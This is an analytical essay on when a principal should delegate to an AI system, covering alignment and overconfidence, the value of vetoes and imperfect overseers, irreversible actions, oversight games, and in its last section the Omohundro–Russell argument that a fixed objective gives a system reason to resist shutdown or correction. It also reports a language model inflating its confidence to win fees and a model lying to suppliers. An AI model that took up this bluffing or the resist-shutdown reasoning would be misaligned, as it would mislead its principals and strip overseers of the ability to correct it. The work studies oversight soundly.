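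Total trust fails if the system is overconfident. Suppose it is 90% sure of events that happen only 70% of the time. She can still let it bet on such events at even odds, because it will win 70% of those bets. But it will also accept a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and loses 4 if it does not. It expects to gain 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 from this bet, while she should expect to lose 0.5.

Theorem 3.4 allows the system's values to differ from hers too. By the theorem, she will be willing to delegate every decision if and only if the system shares every strict preference between options that she would have after learning exactly what it believes and values.

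The proof uses a single disagreement to construct a decision that the principal should make herself. Suppose that if the system had one particular combination of beliefs and values, the principal would want option A and the system would choose option B. The proof then constructs two new options. If the system has that combination, one leads to A and the other to B. If it has any other, both lead to the same result. The system would choose the one that leads to B in the only case where the choice matters, so the principal does better by making the choice herself. The argument requires that options can be combined in this way, that the system is certain of its own beliefs and values, and that the way it breaks ties meets a technical condition.

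Herrmann and colleagues take this to mean that delegating everything demands near-perfect alignment, which is right if "everything" includes any decision that somebody could construct. But the theorem does not measure how much the owner loses from a disagreement. Suppose her system has a bias of only 0.001. If it can order either exactly θ or θ + 0.001, it picks the second and fails the test, yet her loss is only one millionth. No sensible employer would give even a trusted employee authority over every conceivable decision, but few would refuse to delegate at all for that reason.

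The requirement is much weaker for a particular kind of decision. Suppose the principal's only decision is whether to take a bet that pays 1 − x if it rains and costs x if it does not. She thinks rain is 50% likely. The system's forecast is either 60% or 40%, but she believes the system is badly underconfident and that it will certainly rain when the forecast is 60% and certainly stay dry when it is 40%. If x is between 0.4 and 0.6, the system takes the bet on exactly the days when it rains, so she gains by delegating. For any other x, the system does what she would have done without it, so delegating never leaves her worse off. The two still disagree about some bets. If x is 0.9 and the forecast is 60%, the system declines the bet, while she would accept it if she knew the forecast.

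### What an expert with the wrong values is worth

In Herrmann and colleagues' main example, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8, or leave it closed and get 0. Opening it has an expected payoff of 2, so she always opens it if she decides herself. Bob sees one of the two values that are not in the box, which leaves two possibilities. But his utility from opening the box is either 4 higher than Alice's or 3 lower, with equal probability, whatever the box contains.

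Their table lists Bob's choice in each of twelve equally likely cases. Their printed total for his good decisions omits two cases, so the payoffs below come from the table.

| Bob's bias | When he opens the box | Alice's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | Unless he has seen the 8 elsewhere | 2.33 |
| +4 | Always | 2.00 |
| −3 | Only if he has seen the −5 elsewhere | 1.83 |
| +4 or −3, equally likely | | 1.92 |

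Alice should not delegate, as Herrmann and colleagues also conclude, but the decision is much closer than their printed scores suggest. Bob's knowledge would be worth 0.33 to her if he shared her values, but his bias reduces that value by 0.42. When his bias is +4, he opens the box regardless of what he has seen, so his choices are exactly the same as hers. When it is −3, he is too cautious and passes up the 3 or the 8 whenever the −5 is still possible.

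A small enough bias would do no harm. Bob's three possible pairs of values average −1, 1.5 and 5.5, so with any bias between −1.5 and +1 he would make the same decisions as a perfectly aligned expert. If Alice thought his bias was either in that range or −3, she should delegate as long as the chance of a small bias was above one third.

Large differences in values can also be tolerable. In another example from Herrmann and colleagues, a box is equally likely to contain −400, 25, 100 or 225 dollars. The average is −$12.50, so Alice would leave it closed and get nothing. Bob again sees one of the values that are not in the box, but his utility is the square root of the dollar amount, with a minus sign for losses. To him, losing $400 is only four times as bad as gaining $25 is good, so he sometimes opens the box when Alice would not want him to. According to the paper's table of his choices,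 delegating to him still earns her $22.92 on average, compared with $29.17 if he shared her values. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that she should hire him even for a fee of $50, but that is more than twice what his help is worth according to their table.

### How reach changes the sum

The comparison so far assumes that the system faces the same decisions as the principal. But an AI system may have options she lacks and may get into situations she would never have met. Herrmann and colleagues therefore compare her results on the problems she would face with the system's results on the problems it would face.

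They illustrate this with five boxes. Alice can reach three of them, with average contents of 2, 0 and −1.67. She opens a box only if its average is not negative, so her expected payoff over the three is 0.67. Bob has the same beliefs and values, but he can also reach two boxes with averages of 2.5 and 5, so his expected payoff over the five is 1.90. Alice therefore gains by delegating to him, even if he charges her a fee of 1.

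Greater reach can make up for serious misalignment. Suppose a manufacturer pays Bob a commission of 25 for every box he opens, so he opens all five. Their average value to Alice is 1.57, which is still better than the 0.67 she can get without him. If there is also a sixth box that always contains −20, which Bob can open but Alice can't, the commission leads him to open that one too. The average over the six boxes is −2.03, so delegation is now a mistake, although Bob's values have not changed. Herrmann and colleagues point out that, at the extreme, Alice could gain by delegating to somebody who wanted to hurt her, if his worst option was better for her than her own best option.

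A company that gives an AI system access to its email, bank account or production servers changes the result of this sum, even if the system itself stays the same. Evidence that delegation was worthwhile before the system had this access is only weak evidence that it still is.

### Systems and principals that are not ideal reasoners

Herrmann and colleagues assume that both the principal and the system are Bayesian expected-utility maximisers. Each assigns a probability to every possibility, revises it by Bayes' rule when evidence comes in, and chooses the option with the highest expected utility. They concede that this rarely holds in practice, and that a neural network's preferences may be circular or change with the context. They defend the assumption because it gives a standard for how people ought to delegate, and because if safe delegation is hard with a rational and transparent system,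 it will be harder with an opaque one.

The second defence is reasonable for the negative result, that delegating everything requires near-perfect alignment. The positive result, that delegating particular kinds of decision can be rational, hardly needs the assumption about the system. Alice's payoffs depend only on what Bob does in each of the twelve cases, not on why he does it. A principal with a good record of a system's choices on one kind of task can calculate the same average without knowing whether the system has beliefs or values.

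She loses a way to predict a system's behavior on one kind of task from its behavior on another. If a system maximizes a known utility function, she can work out what it will do in an untried situation. If its behavior changes with the context, she can rely on its record only where the new situation resembles the old ones. Andon Labs' tests showed how easily inferences from a record fail. Earlier OpenAI models had scored well without misconduct, but GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers.

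A principal could also learn by trial and error whether to delegate. Herrmann and colleagues simulated a principal who decides in each round whether to choose for herself or to delegate, using a standard algorithm that favors the option with the better payoffs so far. The algorithm settled on the right choice as long as payoffs did not vary much. Rare disasters violate that condition. A system that saves a little money every day and causes a blackout once in ten years will have an excellent record until the blackout. Herrmann and colleagues accept that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise.

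Their framework also requires the principal to form sensible estimates of a system's alignment and accuracy. Two recent experiments bear on whether she can.

### Guessing what a system will choose

*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) reports an experiment with 300 people recruited in the United States in January 2025. Each person made choices in nine economic problems, such as how much of a sum to gamble and how much to give to a stranger, and these choices affected their pay. They then predicted the average choice that an AI chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, made in the same problems when instructed to decide on behalf of a busy human user. A prediction within 10% of the right answer earned a bonus.

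| Problem | People's own choice | People's prediction for the AI | GPT-4o's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| The same, when the stranger receives double | 29 | 33 | 64 |
| Tokens bet on a 35% chance of tripling them, out of 100 | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |

In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. He and colleagues scored the predictions on a scale from 0, where the average prediction matched the human choices, to 1, where it matched the AI's, and the scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.20. These scores slightly overstate how accurate the predictions were, because the scale ignores direction. In the bet with a 35% chance, people expected the AI to gamble more than they did, but it gambled far less.

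People also expected the AI to share their personal tastes. Those who gave the stranger ten tokens more than average predicted that the AI would give about three and a half more. There was no sign that people who used AI more often were less prone to this. Another 300 people, who were asked to predict the choices of other humans, projected their own tastes about as much, but their average predictions were much more accurate.

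He and colleagues also work out how such beliefs affect delegation. In their model, a user thinks the system's bias is only r times its true size, and the scores of 0.08 to 0.20 are estimates of r. In the stock order example, an owner with r = 0.15 would delegate to a system with any bias up to about 1.9 truckloads, although she should stop at 0.289.

Improving the system can then make her worse off. Let r be 0.5, and suppose the system's true bias is 0.6. She thinks it is 0.3, so she keeps the decision and has an expected loss of 0.083. If the developer reduces the bias to 0.5, she thinks it is 0.25, delegates, and loses 0.25 every week. Her loss triples because she starts delegating while the true bias is still too large. This cannot happen to somebody who judges the bias correctly.

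The experiment measured beliefs, and none of the subjects had to decide whether to delegate. GPT-4o is also an old model, and He and colleagues expect that newer ones may come closer to what people predict. They think the tendency to project personal tastes will last longer. One reason to agree is that people with different tastes expected different choices from the same system, and such predictions cannot all be right, however good the system becomes.

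### Relying on a system's own confidence

A principal who cannot judge a system's accuracy might ask the system how confident it is. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, study what happens if the system gains when she relies on it. A user can do a task herself, for a net payoff of 0.50, or pay a system a fee of 0.10 to try it. Success is worth 1 to her. She therefore does better by delegating if the chance of success is above 60%. The system knows whether a task is easy, with an 85% chance of success, or hard, with a 15% chance. It reports high or low confidence, and it earns the fee whether or not it succeeds. The game has two rounds, so a failure in the first can damage the system's reputation in the second.

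Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting by a fee-seeking system is not an equilibrium of this game. If the user believed every report was honest, she would blame bad luck for a failure that followed a confident report. The system would then lose nothing by bluffing, so it would bluff.

They then put a language model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, in the system's place and recorded about 4,000 of its reports. A simulated user who reasoned perfectly by Bayes' rule stood in for the principal. The model knew its true chance of success, so it could not have been honestly mistaken. It reported high confidence on 56% of the hard tasks and 98% of the easy ones. If half of a user's tasks are easy and every system she meets reports like this, a task reported with high confidence has a 59.6% chance of success. That is just below the point at which delegating is worthwhile, so she might as well ignore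 the system.

Over the whole game, a user who took the reports at face value lost 68% of what she could have gained from an honest system. Even if she knew exactly how the system bluffed, 71% of this loss would remain, because she could not tell easy tasks from hard ones when both produced the same report.

The effect also appeared with real mathematics questions, where the model had to estimate its own chances of being right. When asked plainly, it was already overconfident, averaging 82% confidence and 73% accuracy. Playing the game doubled that gap. Among answers it gave with at least 90% confidence, the share that were correct fell from 87% to 74%.

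The prompt told the model that it was a "strategic" agent and that its goal was to maximise its fees. The experiment is a good example of how a proxy objective affects the information that a principal receives from a capable model, but it isn't evidence that commercial systems inflate their confidence without such a goal. The size of the effect also depends on the prompt's wording. Of the several versions that Arghal and colleagues tried, the one used for the main results produced the least bluffing. With the worst version, the user who believed the reports lost 85% of the possible gains.

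### Judging a frontier model

Professional evaluators have more evidence than the subjects of an experiment, but they also struggle to judge whether a system is aligned enough. Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR, which evaluates AI models, examined the claim in October 2026 in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of their safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

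In Herrmann and colleagues' terms, METR's judgement depended more on what the models could do than on what they valued. That can be a good reason to delegate, as the example of the boxes shows, but only until a developer releases a more capable model or a user gives the current one more access.

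## What the right to stop or revise is worth

A principal who cannot tell beforehand which delegated tasks will go wrong may still be able to catch the bad ones as they come up. Premise 4 is that the benefits of being able to do this outweigh the drawbacks. We assume for now that the system does not interfere with this ability, so only the principal's own gains and losses matter.

Let U be her utility from an action that the system proposes, and let stopping the action be worth 0. If she has to decide without learning more, she will allow the action when its expected utility is positive and refuse it otherwise, which gives her max(E[U], 0). Now give her a perfect, free veto, so that she learns U before the action happens and can stop it at no cost. She will allow every good action and stop every bad one, which gives her E[max(U, 0)]. The veto is therefore worth

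E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

Suppose an action is worth 10 with probability 0.9 and −200 with probability 0.1. Its expected utility is 9 − 20 = −11, so without a veto the overseer should refuse it and get 0. With a veto, she can stop the action in the bad case, so she gets 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, an average of 9. The veto is therefore worth 9. Measuring its value from −11 would give 20, which is too high because she could have refused the action without a veto.

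If the possible loss is only 20, the action is worth 9 − 2 = 7 without a veto, and the veto adds 2. The veto adds a tenth of the possible loss until that loss reaches 90. Beyond 90, she would refuse to delegate without a veto, so the veto adds 9 however large the loss.

### Good's theorem

The formula is a special case of a theorem about the *value of information*, the gain in expected utility from learning something before choosing. The statistician I. J. Good published the theorem in 1967 to answer a question from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Ayer asked why a gambler should prefer an estimate of a horse's chances based on a lot of evidence to one based on a little, when each may be correct relative to its evidence. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces earlier versions of the answer to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the logician Janina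 Hosiasson and a 1954 book by Leonard Savage.

Good proved that a person who can make a free observation before choosing never lowers her expected utility by making it, and raises it if the result might change her choice. Suppose the observation has possible results e₁, e₂ and so on, and she can choose among actions A₁, A₂ and so on. If she chooses now, she has to pick one action for all the results, and the best she can expect is

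max over j of Σₖ P(eₖ) × EU(Aⱼ | eₖ).

If she looks first, she can pick the best action for each result, and she expects

Σₖ P(eₖ) × (max over j of EU(Aⱼ | eₖ)).

Whatever the result, the action she picks after looking is at least as good as the one she would have picked in advance, so the average is at least as high. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this to a government that may choose a separate tax regime for each US state. The government can always match the best nationwide regime by using it everywhere, and it does better if different regimes suit different states. A perfect veto is the case where the two actions are allowing and stopping, and the observation reveals U.

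Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* sets out several assumptions that the proof needs. Looking must not change the facts or the options, as lighting a match to check that it is dry would. The person must also be certain that she will revise her beliefs by Bayes' rule and then choose the best action. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* collects several cases that philosophers have constructed in which these assumptions fail and free information does harm. Information is free only if getting it takes no money or time and loses no opportunities.

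Dessein's finding that a veto usually lowers the principal's expected utility is compatible with the theorem. In his model, the principal rules on a proposal without first learning the facts, and her veto changes the options she is offered because the subordinate adjusts his proposals to what she will accept.

### An overseer who makes mistakes

Real oversight costs something and goes wrong in both directions. Suppose an overseer catches 80% of the bad actions, wrongly stops 10% of the good ones and costs 1 per action. With a possible loss of 200, the expected utility of delegating under supervision is

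0.9 × 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0.2 × (−200) − 1 = 8.1 − 4 − 1 = 3.1.

The principal should therefore not delegate the task without supervision, but she should delegate it if an overseer catches more than about 64.5% of the bad actions. Below that rate, she should not delegate it even with supervision.

| | Possible loss of 200 | Possible loss of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Delegate without supervision | −11 | 7 |
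| Delegate with this overseer | 3.1 | 6.7 |
| Delegate with a perfect, free veto | 9 | 9 |

With a possible loss of 20, the same overseer makes her slightly worse off. Acting on his warnings raises her expected utility from 7 to 7.7, as Good's theorem would lead one to expect, but getting the warnings lowers it by 1. Heesen (2013) similarly concludes in *How Much Evidence Should One Collect?* that someone testing a hypothesis should collect little evidence unless the possible loss from a wrong answer is very large relative to the utility lost in collecting it.

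This overseer is worth having only when the possible loss is between about 24 and 355. Below 24, the principal should delegate without him. Above 355, the losses from bad actions he misses outweigh the gains from good ones, and she should keep the task. He is most useful at a loss of 90, where he adds 5.3. When the stakes are very high, an overseer of fixed quality may therefore not be enough, which is a reason to find a better one or not to delegate.

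An overseer who stops every action he has doubts about can do harm even if he works for free. With a possible loss of 10, the system is worth 8 unsupervised and 7.9 under this overseer, because more than half of his alarms are false and each false alarm loses as much value as a true one saves. Good's theorem still holds, but it applies to a principal who treats an alarm as evidence and overrules it when the odds favour going ahead.

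The catch rate can also overstate the value of oversight if the overseer misses the worst cases. Suppose half of the bad actions cost 20 and the other half cost 380, keeping the average at 200. An overseer who catches all of the mild ones and 60% of the severe ones still catches 80% overall. But the expected loss from the ones he misses rises from 4 to 7.6, which makes delegating under supervision worth −0.5. A principal who measures her overseer on ordinary errors could easily overestimate the value of his oversight, since severe errors may be rare and hard to recognise.

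### Harm that cannot be undone

A principal who can easily reverse a system's actions does not always have to foresee problems, because she can let the system proceed and undo whatever turns out badly. When an action is hard to reverse, she has a reason to wait. Economists worked this out for decisions about wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry in the same year argued that the chance to learn more gives extra value to leaving land undeveloped for now.

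Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, presents the argument as a choice over two periods. Someone has to decide whether to develop a tract of land now or preserve it. Development is permanent, and its future benefits become clear only at the start of the second period. If she develops now, she is committed. If she preserves the land, she can choose the better use once she knows the benefits. Compared with fixing the second-period use in advance, this flexibility is worth

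E[max(preserve, develop)] − max(E[preserve], E[develop]),

where the terms in brackets are the second-period benefits of each use. With preservation at 0, this is the formula for the veto. Fisher shows that it is also the value of an option to postpone an investment in a factory whose product has an uncertain price.

Suppose an AI system has negotiated a ten-year supply contract for the owner of the vending business. The contract is worth 10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1, and she will know which in a month. Signing now is worth 7. If the delay costs her 1, waiting is worth 9 − 1 = 8, so she should wait. But if the contract lets her cancel after a month with a loss of only 1, signing now is worth 9 − 0.1 = 8.9, so she should sign. For the same chance of error, a system should have more freedom to act when its mistakes are easy to reverse.

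According to the OECD, the usual cost-benefit rule needs this kind of adjustment when uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more are all present. Fisher adds that the option to postpone has value only because the decision maker learns by waiting and can still act on what she learns. Oversight likewise depends on both learning and the ability to act. An owner who cannot intervene gains little from a detailed log. Wiener's factory owner had the power to halt production, but it did little good because he learned of the trouble too late.

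The original argument concerned all-or-nothing choices, like building on the land or leaving it. Irreversibility less clearly favours caution when a person can choose *how much* to commit. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that it does so in more cases than economists had recognised, but not when people are very unwilling to accept less in one period in exchange for more in another. In that case, a principal who badly needs the system's help this year may be better off committing more now, even though she expects to know more next year.

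### When waiting or stopping does the damage

Fisher's model assumes that a project postponed today will still be available tomorrow, which is often not the case. Suppose the supplier may withdraw the contract during the month, the offer survives with probability *s*, and waiting is otherwise free. Waiting is then worth 9*s*, and the owner should wait only if *s* is above 7/9, or about 78%. If the possible loss is 200, she should wait at any *s*, since signing now has a negative expected value and waiting is free.

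In medicine or an emergency, delay can cause irreversible harm. A system may have only seconds to cut power to a line before it starts a fire, and requiring a person to approve every such step gives up the benefit of acting in time. The case for caution about irreversible steps therefore favours whichever choice leaves more of the valuable options open, which may be to let the system act without human approval.

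A stop may also do harm of its own. The veto formula set the value of stopping at 0, but suppose that a system runs a hospital's power supply and that switching it off, or never having switched it on, costs 50. With a possible loss of 20 from a bad action, the principal will never use the veto, which is then worthless. With a possible loss of 200, she would run the system without a veto and accept an expected −11, because the alternative is −50. The veto raises this to

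0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 9 − 5 = +4,

so it is worth 15, more than the 9 it was worth when stopping did no harm. She has more need of a veto here because she can no longer avoid the danger by declining to delegate. She would gain still more from a backup supply, which makes stopping cheap.

### Revising the objective as the system works

A principal can correct a system without stopping it by giving it a new objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell added this option to their model of a system whose proxy objective includes only J of the attributes the principal values. At regular intervals, she sees the state of the world and can switch the system off, keep its objective or replace it. Each objective can still include only J attributes, but she can change which ones.

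Their first result, Proposition 3, is that a principal who wants the best guarantee against the worst possible behaviour should switch the system off at once and gain nothing. The proof uses a system that raises one named attribute by a tiny amount while destroying a huge amount of an unnamed one. This satisfies the objective because it increases the proxy, but the principal loses utility however soon she intervenes. In the content recommender, such a system would destroy diversity for almost no extra revenue. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the result "unsatisfying and unsurprising", and then assume that the system is *efficient*, meaning that it may take resources from unnamed attributes only to raise the named ones, and that it changes no more than it has to.

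With an efficient system, the principal can do better by naming the J attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning those where another unit of resource currently gains her the most utility. By Theorem 3, if these attributes are strictly more sensitive than the rest, every increase in the proxy within some region around the present state also increases her true utility, because any resource the system takes from an unnamed attribute goes to one that matters more to her at the margin. By Proposition 4, she can keep gaining if she updates the objective before the system leaves each such region.

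In the recommender example, all four attributes count equally in the designers' utility, but an attribute takes more resources to raise the higher it already is, so the lowest attributes are the most sensitive. The starting point is (2, 2, 6, 6), in the order revenue, engagement quality, diversity and well-being, so an objective that names the first two is exactly right there. It stops being right at (5, 5, 5, 5), where all four are equally sensitive. Keeping the objective after that point caused utility to fall from 20 to 14.1.

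The guarantee can run out before the principal reaches the best state, because it requires that the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are not all tied. Suppose that the recommender starts at (3, 3, 3, 8), with a utility of 17, and that each objective can name two attributes. Three attributes tie for most sensitive, so Theorem 3 promises nothing. Proposition 5 gets past this by adding limits on impact. The principal names the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the system has to hold all the others still. If the system finishes each task before the next update, three updates are enough:

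| Attributes named | State afterwards | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | (3, 3, 3, 8) | 17 |
| Revenue and well-being | (6.4, 3, 3, 6.4) | 18.8 |
| Engagement quality and well-being | (6.4, 5, 3, 5) | 19.4 |
| Revenue and diversity | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20 |

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under their assumptions, this procedure always converges to the best possible state for the principal, even though the system never has a complete objective. That makes theirs the strongest result in favour of Premise 4.

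Repeated correction also requires the principal to observe every attribute at each update, including ones like community well-being that are very hard to measure, and to know how much each is worth to her at the margin. The model limits how many attributes she can name at a time, but she can name any of them when she needs to. Repeated correction therefore helps a principal who knows what she values but cannot fit it all into one objective. It helps much less if she left something out because it had never occurred to her, unless she recognises the damage when she sees it.

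### Whether people can keep up

Proposition 4 requires corrections frequent enough that the system cannot move the world out of the region where the current objective is safe before the next one. The distance it can move the world between corrections is at most its speed multiplied by the time between them, so a system that changes the world a thousand times faster needs correction a thousand times as often. Designers who review the recommender every week can halt it near the peak if it takes ten weeks to go from (2, 2, 6, 6) to its final state. If it takes ten minutes, diversity and well-being will already be at zero by their first review.

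Many AI systems would fail this test if a person had to review everything they did. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) treat this as a practical constraint: people cannot always monitor every decision in real time, and an agent must sometimes act without permission to be useful for automation. They cite the *International AI Safety Report*, which says people may lose control of a system that does not resist, either because they trust it too much or because its decisions become too numerous or too complex to check.

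However, the condition limits how fast the world changes, and a system can compute quickly without changing the world quickly. A purchasing system that drafts a thousand orders a minute leaves plenty of time to correct them if they go out once a day. A principal can therefore often meet the condition by adding delays, releasing changes to a few users first or capping how much the system can spend between reviews. These measures give up some of the benefit of speed, and they do not suit tasks like stopping a fire, which depend on acting at once.

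A principal who cannot review every action has to choose what happens to the rest. In the earlier example, the action with a possible loss of 200 is worth −11 on average if it goes ahead unchecked and 3.1 if the overseer checks it. If he checks a random share of such actions and the rest go ahead, he has to check at least 78% of them for delegation to be worthwhile. If the rest are blocked, delegation is worthwhile at any share, but the principal loses the good actions among them.

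She can do better if the checks go where the danger is. Suppose the system can pick out a fifth of its actions that includes all the bad ones. In a hundred actions, 80 good ones then go ahead unchecked. The overseer checks ten good actions, of which he lets nine through, and ten bad ones, of which he misses two. The total is

800 + 90 − 400 − 20 = 470,

or 4.7 per action. That is more than the 3.1 from checking everything, because the overseer interferes with fewer good actions and costs less. The gain depends on the system's knowing which actions are risky and being willing to point them out.

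### The Oversight Game

Overman and Bayati model this kind of rationing. They take a trained agent whose behaviour nobody can alter and add a layer that decides, at each step, whether the agent should *act* on its own or *ask*. At the same time, the human decides whether to *trust* or to *check*. The agent's proposed action goes ahead unless the system asks and the human checks, in which case she can replace the action or shut the system down. She cannot override a system that acts without asking, because Overman and Bayati want to model settings where forced intervention is too burdensome or not feasible.

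Overman and Bayati's main theorem gives conditions under which the human is no worse off when the system prefers acting to asking. The interaction must be a *Markov potential game*, in which a single function, the potential, changes by exactly as much as a player's expected utility when only that player changes policy. The human's expected utility equals the potential plus a term that depends only on the system's policy. If the system does better by acting than by asking at some step, the potential rises, and the human is at least as well off provided that the extra term does not fall. Overman and Bayati call this condition the ask-burden assumption, and it amounts to assuming that the human doesn't benefit from questions for their own sake.

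The simplest way to satisfy both conditions is to give the system and the human the same reward, as Overman and Bayati do in their main experiments. They acknowledge that the theorem is then straightforward, since whatever helps one helps the other. If each player also has a private reward of up to κ per step, the human can lose at most 4κ/(1 − γ) when the system gains by acting, where γ is the weight on each step relative to the one before. With γ at 0.99, a private reward of 0.1 per step allows a loss of up to 40, because small conflicts of interest can add up over a long task.

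The shared reward penalises unsafe actions and charges a small cost for each question and each check. Overman and Bayati prove that if any safe pair of policies exists, the one with the least oversight is stable, in the sense that neither player can cut costs on its own without making things unsafe. But the two can also settle into a bad habit. The payoffs below use the costs from one of their experiments, at a step where the agent's next action is sure to be unsafe:

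| | Human trusts | Human checks |
|---|---|---|
| System acts | −50 | −50.1 |
| System asks | −50.1 | −0.2 |

If the human always trusts the system, asking only makes the result worse, and if the system never asks, so does checking. Neither side can do better by changing its behavior alone. With a penalty this large, the two can easily get out of this situation, because asking is worthwhile as soon as the human checks more than one time in 500. If the action has only a 1% chance of being unsafe, she has to check more than one time in five. Both sides are therefore most likely to let oversight lapse when the danger is rare.

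The experiment behind these costs used a grid of 120 squares. An agent learned an efficient route to a goal, and then lava appeared at three places along it. The simulated human could recognise danger but did not know the route, so her corrections were random moves that avoided the lava. Violations began at about 15% and fell to zero halfway through training. By the end, both players were intervening at about 28% of steps, down from about half, and the agent still reached the goal. Violations also fell to zero when Overman and Bayati tried different costs for the two players.

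Their larger experiment uses 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant handles email, payments or smart locks for a user whose instructions are incomplete. One user asks it to place a first trade on the cryptocurrency exchange Binance without saying how much to trade or whether to buy or sell. Two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model played the system and the human, and each learned separately from the shared reward. In ten training runs, the system learned to ask at 99.4% of the risky steps and 3.9% of the safe ones, and the simulated human learned to check at 99.8% of the risky steps and 2.7% of the safe ones.

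These are good results for coordination, and the test used 30 scenarios that neither model had trained on. But the simulated human never grew tired, and the experiment was built so that a check always prevented the harm, which amounts to a 100% catch rate at checked steps in the earlier example. The experiment therefore supports the claim that two learners can find out where to direct oversight, but it leaves open how well a person would do when asked to check.

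### When the system knows about a danger

When the system asks a question, the human may learn that it has found something wrong, even before she investigates. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, adds this effect to the Oversight Game. In this version, only the human knows what she values, and only the system knows whether its proposed action is safe. Asking and checking can each carry a penalty. To make the problem solvable, Tong assumes that an action in one round does not change the situation in the next, although each side keeps what it has learned. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments.

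In its main example, a warehouse robot proposes to grab an item from a high shelf at speed. If the shelf is sound, this is worth 430 to the operator. If a bracket has partly collapsed, it is worth −840. The robot's sensors can detect the damage, but the operator can't see it from the floor. She puts the chance of a bad bracket at 30%, so the grab has an expected value of

0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 301 − 252 = +49.

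Asking the operator a question carries a penalty of 100, and stopping the robot carries none. Suppose the robot finds a broken bracket. If it asked and the operator took the question as a routine request, she would still expect +49 and let the robot go ahead. The robot can predict this, so it avoids the penalty by not asking, and the stack topples. Tong calculates that an operator who infers nothing from a question will step in only if she already puts the probability of danger above about 34%.

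Now suppose the robot and the operator both understand that the robot asks only when it has found damage. The operator will stop it every time it asks, and her expected value rises from 49 to 271, which is 301 minus an average loss of 30 from asking. The robot is unsure how much she minds a toppled stack, since some operators might prefer to go ahead regardless. Asking is still worthwhile on average if the chance that she minds is above 100/840, or about 12%. This threshold does not depend on how common broken brackets are, because she knows from the question that this one is broken.

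Questions lose this power if the robot asks too often. If it asked before every grab, a question would tell the operator nothing new. The operator would go back to expecting +49 and let it proceed, and the team would lose 100 each time by asking, for an average of −51. Always asking is therefore worse here than never asking, even though it might look like the safest policy. Tong proposes designing the interface so that people treat questions as warnings, or keeping questions rare enough to be informative.

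An operator who ignores warnings may also learn from experience. In this example, nine out of ten grabs from a broken shelf topple the stack or drop the item, and this never happens with a sound shelf, so she would usually discover the problem after one accident. Learning takes longer when the results of good and bad actions look more alike. Tong also considers a robot that keeps asking even though the operator ignores its first question. If she updates her beliefs before the next round, the robot wastes one question and has one accident before she starts heeding its warnings. This helps only if the same danger persists and they can recover from the first accident.

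Both models assume that the part of the system that decides when to ask has the same goals as the human. The warehouse robot shares the operator's reward, so it warns her whenever it expects her to respond and the warning would increase that reward on balance. A robot that earned a commission on every retrieval would have a reason not to report the bracket, much as the fee-seeking language model in Arghal and colleagues' experiment had a reason to report high confidence on hard tasks.

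## Whether a fixed objective gives a system reason to resist correction

The calculations so far depend on the assumption that the principal's power to correct the system will still work when she uses it. Premise 5 is that the system will leave that power intact. The main objection to this premise is the claim that almost any fixed objective is easier to achieve if the system keeps running, so a system with such an objective has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Here, a system has a reason to do something if doing it scores higher by the system's objective, whether or not the system fears death or enjoys power.

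### The argument step by step

In *AGI-08 Talk*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) made the argument using the example of a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. The argument can be set out in five steps.

1. The system picks the action with the highest expected utility by its objective.
2. It must keep running, with the same objective, to achieve what it aims at.
3. People might switch it off or change its objective, and the system can foresee this.
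4. Some action open to the system would make this less likely.
5. By the system's objective, that action gains more than it costs.

If all five hold, the system takes the action.

Omohundro supports the first step by arguing that inconsistent preferences can waste an agent's resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles, using up time and fuel without ending up better off by his own standards. Omohundro expects that a system that can modify itself will remove such inconsistencies until it behaves like an expected-utility maximiser.

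The second step applies to both shutdown and changes to the objective. A chess robot can't win games while it is off, so it has reason to resist shutdown. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) argues that the robot would also resist being made to value checkers, because it would then expect to play less chess. Omohundro allows for exceptions. For example, a system that would otherwise be shut down may accept a revised objective that keeps part of the old one, since it would still get to play some chess. He calls self-protection and similar tendencies "drives", by which he means "tendencies which will be acted upon unless something explicitly contradicts them".

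Russell makes the same argument about a robot that fetches coffee. In Scientific American, he wrote that the robot has an interest in its own survival because it cannot fetch coffee if it is dead, not because the interest is innate or people put it there. *Fetch The Coffee!* quotes a stronger claim of his: if there is any chance, however small, that a human will switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables the human, then the best plan for fetching the coffee includes pressing the button. This is correct if pressing the button has no downside for the robot's objective, but if there is any downside at all, pressing it is not worthwhile when the chance of being switched off is small enough.

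### Finish or resist

Suppose that finishing a task is worth 10 to the system, that there is a 20% chance that someone will stop it first, and that preventing the stop costs 1. If the system does nothing about the stop, it can expect

0.8 × 10 = 8.

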